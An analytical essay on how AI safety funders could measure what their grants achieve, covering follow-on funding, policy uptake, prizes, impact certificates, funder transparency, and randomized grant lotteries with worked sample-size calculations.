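Founders of new organizations often point to the money they raised after their first grant. Halcyon Futures reports 30 new organizations launched and $500 million in follow-on funding, according to Manifund. That averages nearly $17 million per launch, though one or two large investments could make up most of the total. Halcyon also backs companies, so some of the money may have come from investors seeking a profit.

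Public programmes also use follow-on funding as a measure. Berkeley Lab reports that follow-on funding for companies led by fellows of Cyclotron Road, its programme for scientists who start businesses, rose from $1 billion to more than $3 billion in under 18 months. Some of the money will pay for factories, and investors who fund a factory usually expect its products to find customers.

AI safety nonprofits rarely have customers, so follow-on funding mostly measures what other funders think. It is useful evidence only if the later funder forms its own view. When one funder supplies over half the field's money, many organizations will raise their next grant from that funder. BlueDot, for example, receives money from Coefficient and also introduces its own grantees to Coefficient. If Coefficient then funded those grantees, its grants would count as evidence for a programme it already funds.

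A programme can increase the total funding its grantees later raise by choosing founders who are already well connected, or by encouraging them to raise more than they need. The total also rises when the whole field has more money, as it does in 2026. Even so, Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* lists among the successes of its programme on careers and effective giving grantees that helped launch organizations which later raised large sums. A funder could estimate how much its grantees would have raised anyway by tracking how much its rejected finalists raised over the same period.

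### Use by companies and governments

Safety research reduces risk only if it changes what AI companies or governments do, so uptake is closer to the goal than any measure of publications or careers. 80,000 Hours gives several examples of influential work that relied on philanthropy, including the research group METR's widely used chart of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and a campaign that helped stop a ban on state AI laws in the United States. It adds that many of the people governments hired for their AI safety institutes had built their experience through grant-funded programmes. These claims are plausible, but 80,000 Hours doesn't test them, and it depends mainly on the field's largest funder.

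Most public announcements in this area report spending rather than whether anyone used the work. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has announced the winners of its Alignment Project, but it is too early for results. The Frontier Model Forum runs a fund that AI companies help pay for, and the fund gave Apollo Research a grant for tools that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model. That suggests the companies are interested. It would be better evidence that the work is useful if a company ran the tools on its own agents and delayed a release because of what it found.

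Companies also adopt some safety work because it improves their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, became a standard method partly because it made chatbots more helpful. People in AI safety still disagree about whether it has made the world safer. A grantee could therefore get credit for adoption by offering companies something they already wanted.

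Policy successes are hard to attribute to a single grant because if twenty groups lobby for an amendment and it passes, each can report a success. An evaluator could compare drafts of the law with what each group proposed and when, then ask officials which advice changed the text, without revealing which group had commissioned the question. This would expose the weakest claims, though it wouldn't establish what would have happened if one group had stayed silent. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a study.

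### Paying for finished work

A funder can reward projects that have already succeeded instead of predicting which ones will. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised more than $100,000 in prizes for research done that year on AI systems that accept human correction. Researchers don't have to apply, because the fund's manager, Max Harms, looks for good work himself.

Prizes spare researchers the work of writing proposals, which can be considerable for the fund's ordinary grants. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports over 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million in total, and only eight grants, totaling $132,000. Harms thought many more applicants deserved money.

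A prize measures the judge's opinion of the result. Here the only judge is Harms, and *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* explains that he has long experience in alignment research but had never made grants before. Researchers could learn to write what he likes. He has tried to prevent this by inviting work on the drawbacks of corrigibility, and in the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* he said he had set aside prize money for a critic of the idea.

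A prize for finished work can only encourage people who expect to win a later one, or help the winner do more. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) awarded the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for a tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, so the prize probably made little difference to what the institute could afford. The prize may have mattered more as a signal that Open Philanthropy would reward work that challenged its views.

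Impact certificates are meant to help people who can't afford to wait for a prize. A researcher sells investors a share of any future prize money and uses the proceeds to do the work. Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a one in four chance of winning a $100,000 prize from a funder. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay up to $25,000 for the certificate, so the project can go ahead. The investor also has a reason to judge the researcher carefully.

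The weakness is that a certificate's value can't fall below zero. Suppose the same project also has a one in four chance of doing $300,000 of harm. Its expected value is minus $50,000 (0.25 × $100,000 − 0.25 × $300,000), but the investor would still pay up to $25,000, because someone else bears the harm. A funder could reduce the problem by refusing to reward any project that was dangerous when it began, even if it turned out well. Manifund has experimented with impact certificates, but there seems to be no public evaluation of whether investors chose better projects than grantmakers would have.

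### When one grant in fifty matters most

All these measures become less reliable if a few grants produce nearly all the value, as many AI safety funders expect. Suppose one grant in 50 is worth 100 units and the other 49 are worth 0.1 each. The true average is about 2.1 units per grant. An evaluator who picks 20 grants at random misses every great success with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

| Great successes among the 20 | Chance | Average the evaluator reports |
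|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.1 |
| One | 27% | 5.1 |
| Two or more | 6% | 10 or more |

So two in three 20-grant reviews would report an average about twenty times too low, and nearly all the rest would report more than twice the true average. No possible result comes near the true average. The evaluator would need to review 149 grants to have a 95% chance of including at least one great success. At this rate, a review of 23 grants, like Sempere's, would include no great successes 63% of the time, so his review provides little evidence about whether the fund's riskiest grants paid off.

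Comparisons between funders are also unreliable. Suppose a second funder is twice as good as the first, with a great success in one grant out of 25. If an evaluator looked at 20 grants from each, the better funder would have more great successes only 43% of the time. The two would tie 40% of the time, and the worse funder would have more in the remaining 17%.

An evaluator can avoid some of this by starting from the successes. They could ask independent experts to name the 30 most valuable AI safety projects of the past ten years, then find out who funded each one early and who turned it down. This would catch the rare cases that a random sample misses, but experts might be drawn to famous projects. The evaluator would also have to consider how much each funder spent, because a funder that backed everything would look very successful. The experts should name the most harmful projects too,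 since great harms can be as rare as great successes.

Funders can also check their predictions against results. If a funder estimates that each of 500 grants has a 2% chance of becoming a great success, about ten should become one. If none does, the funder was almost certainly too optimistic. This tests whether grantmakers know how often they are right, but not whether their money caused the successes.

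### What funders publish

AI safety funders say much more about where their money goes than about what it achieves. None of the main funders appears to have published a systematic comparison of what its AI safety grants achieved with what it originally expected. Manifund's survey of funders on 1 November 2026 found gaps even in the lists of grants.

| Funder | Public record | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
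| Coefficient Giving | A searchable list of grants | At least three large recent grants, including $160M to Resolution |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Grants it makes through Manifund | Most others; an outside database itemizes only 9% of its estimated giving |
| Astralis Foundation | Names of some grantees | Yearly totals, which come from a job advertisement |
| BlueDot Impact | A running total and number of grants | Any total for its Seed Grants |
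| Schmidt Sciences | A directory of awards up to 2025 | The awards from its 2026 calls |

The Long-Term Future Fund used to explain its grants publicly more often. Its *August 2019* (2019) report describes 13 grants worth $415,697 and gives the reasons for each, mostly written by the manager who most favored it. Later that year, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka apologized for much shorter explanations and blamed a lack of time. The fund's last full report covers grants up to March 2024.

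After a recent call for careers programmes, which wasn't limited to AI safety, Coefficient Giving published an estimate that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. It called its numbers early and uncertain, and said applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results. A leader at MATS says Coefficient has also studied the programme in detail several times but hasn't released its findings.

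Funders and evaluators have several reasons for keeping judgements private. Sempere shared his grades of individual grants with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them. He thought a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk, and that his own mistakes could do them lasting damage. He also refused to grade grants if people had told him something about them in another context. Referees and grantmakers might be less frank if they expected applicants to read their comments.

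Others doubt that evaluation is worth the effort yet. The MATS leader argues that the few people who understand the field well enough to judge its programmes are busy, and that short-term measures may mislead because nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe. Some funders think the time would be better spent on the next grant.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish a frank assessment of a student who received $20,000, but a much weaker one for an organization with fifty staff and a $25 million grant. The organization's leaders can answer criticism, and its other donors would benefit from knowing how it is doing. Funders could publish full reviews of their largest grants and only totals for small ones, as Sempere did. They could also record their predictions in a sealed file and let an outsider score them later, which would keep referees' comments confidential while showing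 how often the grantmakers were right.

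## Lotteries and trials on funders' own decisions

Even with a perfect record of grantmakers' predictions, a funder can't know what its grantees would have done without the money. To find out, it needs a group of similar people who didn't get a grant, and the surest way to create one is to choose recipients at random. Science funders have mostly used lotteries for a different purpose, to divide money fairly among proposals that reviewers can't rank.

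A funder that only wants to divide its money fairly can hold a lottery and pay the winners. To learn what its grants achieve, it also has to follow the applicants who lost, choose a measure of success in advance, and have enough applicants to detect a difference between the two groups. Stafford (2025) quotes a 1998 article in *The Lancet* in which D. S. Greenberg wanted to combine the two purposes by awarding grants by chance and evaluating the resulting science a few years later.

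### What lotteries have changed so far

Partial randomization is a lottery among proposals that reviewers judge fundable but cannot reliably rank. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013, and several European funders have followed. They hope to treat applicants more fairly and spare panels long arguments over nearly equal proposals. After running simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit concluded in 2025 that the evidence was too weak to call partial randomization "a highly impactful and effective tool".

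Coe gives two reasons to doubt lotteries. First, reviewers still have to decide which proposals enter the draw, and they can make the same errors there. Second, two proposals scored 0.2 of a mark apart presumably differ a little, and he asks why a gap of one mark or ten should matter if that one doesn't.

How much information a lottery loses depends on how noisy the scores are and how far apart they are. Suppose an average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.4, as in the UK trial of distributed review, and that quality and errors are normally distributed. A proposal that scores a fifth of a standard deviation above another is then the better one about 55% of the time. This rises to 72% with a lead of one standard deviation and 88% with a lead of two. A lottery between proposals with close scores therefore loses very little information, but it loses steadily more as the gap widens.

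The clearest effect of lotteries so far is on who applies. In 2022 the British Academy began a lottery for its Small Research Grants in the humanities and social sciences, which are worth about £10,000. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, about 60% pass, and the awards are drawn at random from those. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of awards stayed slightly below their share of applications, so most of the gain came from more of them applying.

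*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) estimates that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year. It also used data on two of the academy's fellowship schemes to separate the lottery's effect from general trends. The result could interest AI safety funders who want to reach people outside their own networks. But if the number of awards stays the same, going from 600 applicants to 1,100 cuts each applicant's chance of an award by 45%. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it can't yet judge the research.

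A German funder put the lottery before peer review. Applicants sent outlines of at most 1,500 characters, and the funder drew 500 applicants to write full proposals. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that 10% more women applied, that the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%, and that estimated costs fell by 68%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed.

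This version would be a poor fit for AI safety if a few projects produce most of the value. If 5,000 people apply and 50 have exceptional ideas, a random draw of 500 keeps only five of those 50 on average, before any reviewer has read a full proposal. The study's counterargument is that nobody has shown conventional review to be better at finding such ideas.

Applicants seem willing to accept a lottery if reviewers screen the proposals first. Wang cites a survey in which applicants to the New Zealand scheme favored randomization by about two to one, though people who dislike lotteries may not have applied. Scientists in another survey rejected pure chance but accepted a draw after peer review. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the British Academy's chief executive saw greater acceptance among rejected applicants.

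Opinions were more mixed at the University of Leeds, which tried a lottery on an internal fund. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, report that six of 26 eligible applications entered the draw and one won. Participants' accounts suggested that the lottery made the process modestly more efficient and less biased, but some participants worried about fairness and quality. Davies and Ingram advise funders to show applicants how much chance already affects ordinary review.

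### When a lottery passes over a better proposal

Suppose a funder can afford two of four projects. Reviewers gave project A scores between 8 and 9, and gave B, C and D scores between 5 and 7. If the threshold for entering a simple lottery is 5, all four projects enter and A is rejected half the time, even though its lowest score is higher than any other project's highest.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) makes this objection and proposes a remedy called MERIT. The funder gives each proposal a range of plausible quality, such as its lowest to highest score. If one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, the funder may not choose the weaker proposal and leave out the stronger. Within that limit, MERIT sets the odds to maximize the expected number of truly best proposals funded in the worst case the ranges allow. In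 the example, A always gets a grant, and B, C and D each have a one in three chance of the other. A project with scores from 2 to 9 would overlap with all four, so MERIT also leaves room for projects that divide reviewers.

The same paper proves that if a funder has and trusts a complete probability model linking scores to quality, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a lottery. A lottery therefore needs another justification, such as distrust of the model, fairness, saved time or the chance to learn.

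Small changes in scores can still shift the odds sharply. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing lottery designs on reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Changing one review by one point could move a proposal's chance by more than 0.3. They suggest making the chance rise in a straight line with the score u:

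p = w × u + b, with p kept between 0 and 1.

The slope w sets how much scores affect the chances of funding, and the funder picks b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. If there are two grants, w is 2, and the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, then b is −0.6 and the chances are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the third score rises to 0.45, its chance rises only to 0.25.

A funder can learn from a lottery with unequal odds if it records each project's chance of winning and weights the results accordingly. Projects that were certain to win or lose add nothing to the comparison between winners and losers, so a funder learns less about its favourites the closer it comes to guaranteeing them funding.

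### Where AI safety funders could draw lots

A lottery requires a funder to have more fundable proposals than it can pay for, and the proposals must be similar enough to substitute for one another. Open calls for small grants come closest to meeting these conditions. For example, reviewers for grantmaking.ai's open call endorsed many more projects than it could fund. The Transformative AI Fund and Coefficient's open call for training and events could also meet the conditions when money runs short. BlueDot makes enough small grants, but it has not published how many good applicants it turns away.

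A draw could also help with applications that funders can't judge properly. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Scott Alexander tells rejected applicants that many had great ideas he couldn't fund, sometimes because of complicated conflicts of interest or because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. A draw would keep conflicts of interest out of the final selection, though someone without a conflict would still have to decide who enters.

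When Coefficient recruits a founder for a particular organization, it has no second proposal to include in a lottery. The same is true of most grants by Macroscopic, Astralis and Longview, which find projects themselves. These funders give most of the field's money. A lottery would make little sense for their largest grants anyway, because a $160 million research organization has no near equivalent.

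AI writing tools create another problem for open calls. If a chatbot can get a weak proposal over the threshold for entering the lottery, applicants can improve their odds by submitting more proposals. A funder would have to allow only one application per person and check that each applicant had done some relevant work.

### How large a trial has to be

Suppose grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners by lot from the 91 endorsed applications and kept the other 58 as a comparison group. A year later, someone who doesn't know who won checks whether each project met its goal. If the same share p succeeds in both groups, the difference between them will still vary by chance, with a standard error of

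√(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called 80% power. That takes a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With a success rate near 30%, this comes to

2.8 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/33 + 1/58)) ≈ 0.28,

or 28 percentage points. The grants would have to raise the success rate from 30% to about 58%.

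A $30,000 grant might do that for people who would otherwise have to take another job. But if the true effect were 10 points, the trial would have only about a one-in-six chance of showing a statistically significant gain. Any significant gain would also overstate the effect by a factor of about two or more, because an estimate would have to be at least about 20 points to reach significance.

For smaller effects, the number of projects needed in each group is

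n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 projects in each group. The table shows what several schemes could detect at a success rate near 30% if chance had decided their grants.

| Scheme | Funded | Not funded | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund in 2025, with 20 more fundable projects | 20 | 20 | 41 points |
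| grantmaking.ai | 33 | 58 | 28 points |
| Alignment Project, if all 101 full proposals were fundable | 60 | 41 | 26 points |
| Five rounds like grantmaking.ai's | 165 | 290 | 13 points |
| BlueDot, refusing one fundable applicant in five | 1,021 | 255 | 9 points |

Only BlueDot makes nearly enough grants to detect a modest effect on its own. If it had refused half of the 1,276 grants that Manifund counted, it would have had 638 people in each group, just short of the 680 needed. However, its grants are small, and many may raise the chance of success by less than five percentage points.

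No scheme in the table could measure the rare great successes that many funders hope for. Detecting a rise in their rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 projects in each group, while the Long-Term Future Fund made a little over 820 grants in nine years.

Money from other funders makes a grant's effect harder to measure. If 30% of the unfunded group find equivalent grants elsewhere, a true effect of 40 points shrinks to a measured 28. This is likely in AI safety, where several funders often consider the same applications. According to Manifund, grantmaking.ai already requires its grantees to post quarterly updates and report other funding they receive during the round. A funder running a trial would need the same information from unfunded applicants and might have to pay them a small fee for it.

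Testing whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel requires a different kind of trial, in which both groups get grants. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) described a hypothetical trial at a large British funder of health research in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*. It would need 132 funded studies per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect, or 1,320 applications in total at a 20% success rate. Recruiting them would take 7.3 years, and the first results for patients would arrive in about year 17. AI safety projects can show results sooner, but funding 264 of them would still take eight rounds of grantmaking.ai.

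### Cheaper ways to learn

A funder has many more applications and reviews than grants. In an example by Stafford and colleagues, a call with 100 applications has 300 applicants and 400 reviews, but only 10 awards. Experiments on the application process are therefore more practical than experiments on awards. If grantmaking.ai had sent a short form to 219 applicants and a long one to another 219, it could have detected a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the hours spent applying, without refusing anyone money.

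Shadow experiments take even fewer resources. The funder makes its usual decisions and calculates what a lottery would have done. Suppose 30 of the 91 endorsed projects came from people with no contacts in the field. A lottery for 33 grants would fund about 11 of these 30 on average, and rarely fewer than seven. If the actual round funded four, the organizers would have good reason to ask whether personal contacts had influenced the final choice.

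Grantmakers can also record two forecasts before each decision, one of what the project will achieve with the grant and one without it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has made estimates of this kind for AI safety projects under different funding scenarios. One of its tests counts only documented actions that took substantial resources and were explicitly based on the project's new work. After an ordinary grant, the funder can check only the forecast for the funded case. With a lottery, it can check both kinds of forecast, one against the funded group and the other against the unfunded group. Adjusting for the forecasts also reduces the number of projects the trial needs, by about a quarter if their correlation with the results is 0.5.

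Having two grantmakers independently rate the same 20 applications would show only roughly how closely they agree. If the observed correlation between their ratings were 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 applications, the range would be 0.34 to 0.63. This test suits small grants best, because 100 full investigations would take too much staff time. The organizers of grantmaking.ai considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for their first round, so they missed an easy chance to measure how closely reviewers agree.

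Old records may already allow a useful comparison between similarly rated applicants who were and weren't funded. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Bergal calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new bar. Applicants with similar ratings in 2023 were probably refused for lack of money, and the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). If EA Funds still has the ratings, it could compare what applicants from both years are doing now.

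That comparison would take only some staff time, but the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, so the group from 2022 would probably contain a few dozen people. Other money was also scarcer after the FTX collapse, and the fund's rating standards may have changed between the two years. Despite these problems, the result would be better evidence about the effect of small AI safety grants than grantees' own opinions.

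Several funders could pool their data to get a larger sample. Each would keep every applicant's rating from before the decision and record, 18 months later, whether the person works in AI safety and who funded that work. An analyst would compare funded with unfunded applicants within each fund and then average the results, so differences in applicant strength between funds wouldn't bias the comparison. Applicants would have to consent, and the funders would need someone they all trusted to hold the data.

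Public funders have begun to organize such work. The UK Metascience Unit's remit includes large randomized trials and shadow experiments on UKRI's own procedures. Coefficient, the largest AI safety funder, helped pay under its old name for the unit's £5 million call for research into how other institutions fund science, but it doesn't appear to have published a trial of its own AI grants.

### Withholding money when time is short

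The strongest reason against a trial is that it may leave promising safety work unfunded. The size of that loss depends on whether the projects that lose the draw would otherwise have been funded. grantmaking.ai had $1 million and turned down at least 58 endorsed projects without a lottery, so a lottery would have changed which projects won but not how many. The loss would have been the advantage of the reviewers' final choices over a random draw from the 91 projects. If those choices were 10% better, the lottery would have wasted the equivalent of $100,000.

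The objection is stronger when a funder can afford every good project. The funder could pay half of them now and the rest six months later, comparing the two groups just before the second payment. If the work has a constant hazard rate of 20% a year of coming too late, a six-month delay loses 1 − e^(−0.2 × 0.5), or about 9.5%, of the work's value. If grantmaking.ai had raised the $2.8 million needed for all 91 projects, delaying half the money would have cost the equivalent of about $133,000 (9.5% of $1.4 million), and more if some applicants took other jobs.

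The six funders with open applications expect to give $142 million in 2026. If a trial helped them use that money 1% better, it would be worth $1.4 million, so even a one in ten chance of that improvement would roughly cover the trial's cost. But a single round could detect only a very large effect, and six months is too short to see most results. The delay would be hard to justify unless several funders ran the same trial together.

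Funders should leave some grants out of the lottery, such as work on a bill that comes to a vote next month or a project that everyone thinks is outstanding. They can limit the lottery to applications they feel unsure about, where they expect a refusal to do the least harm. The result would then apply only to those applications, which are also the ones funders most need help deciding on.

Coefficient could run a trial by randomly choosing which comparable projects in its backlog get attention first, then comparing them with those still waiting. This would not make any project wait longer on average. With 20 projects in each group, the trial could detect only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points. If Muehlhauser is right about how much good work is waiting for a grantmaker, an effect that large is possible.
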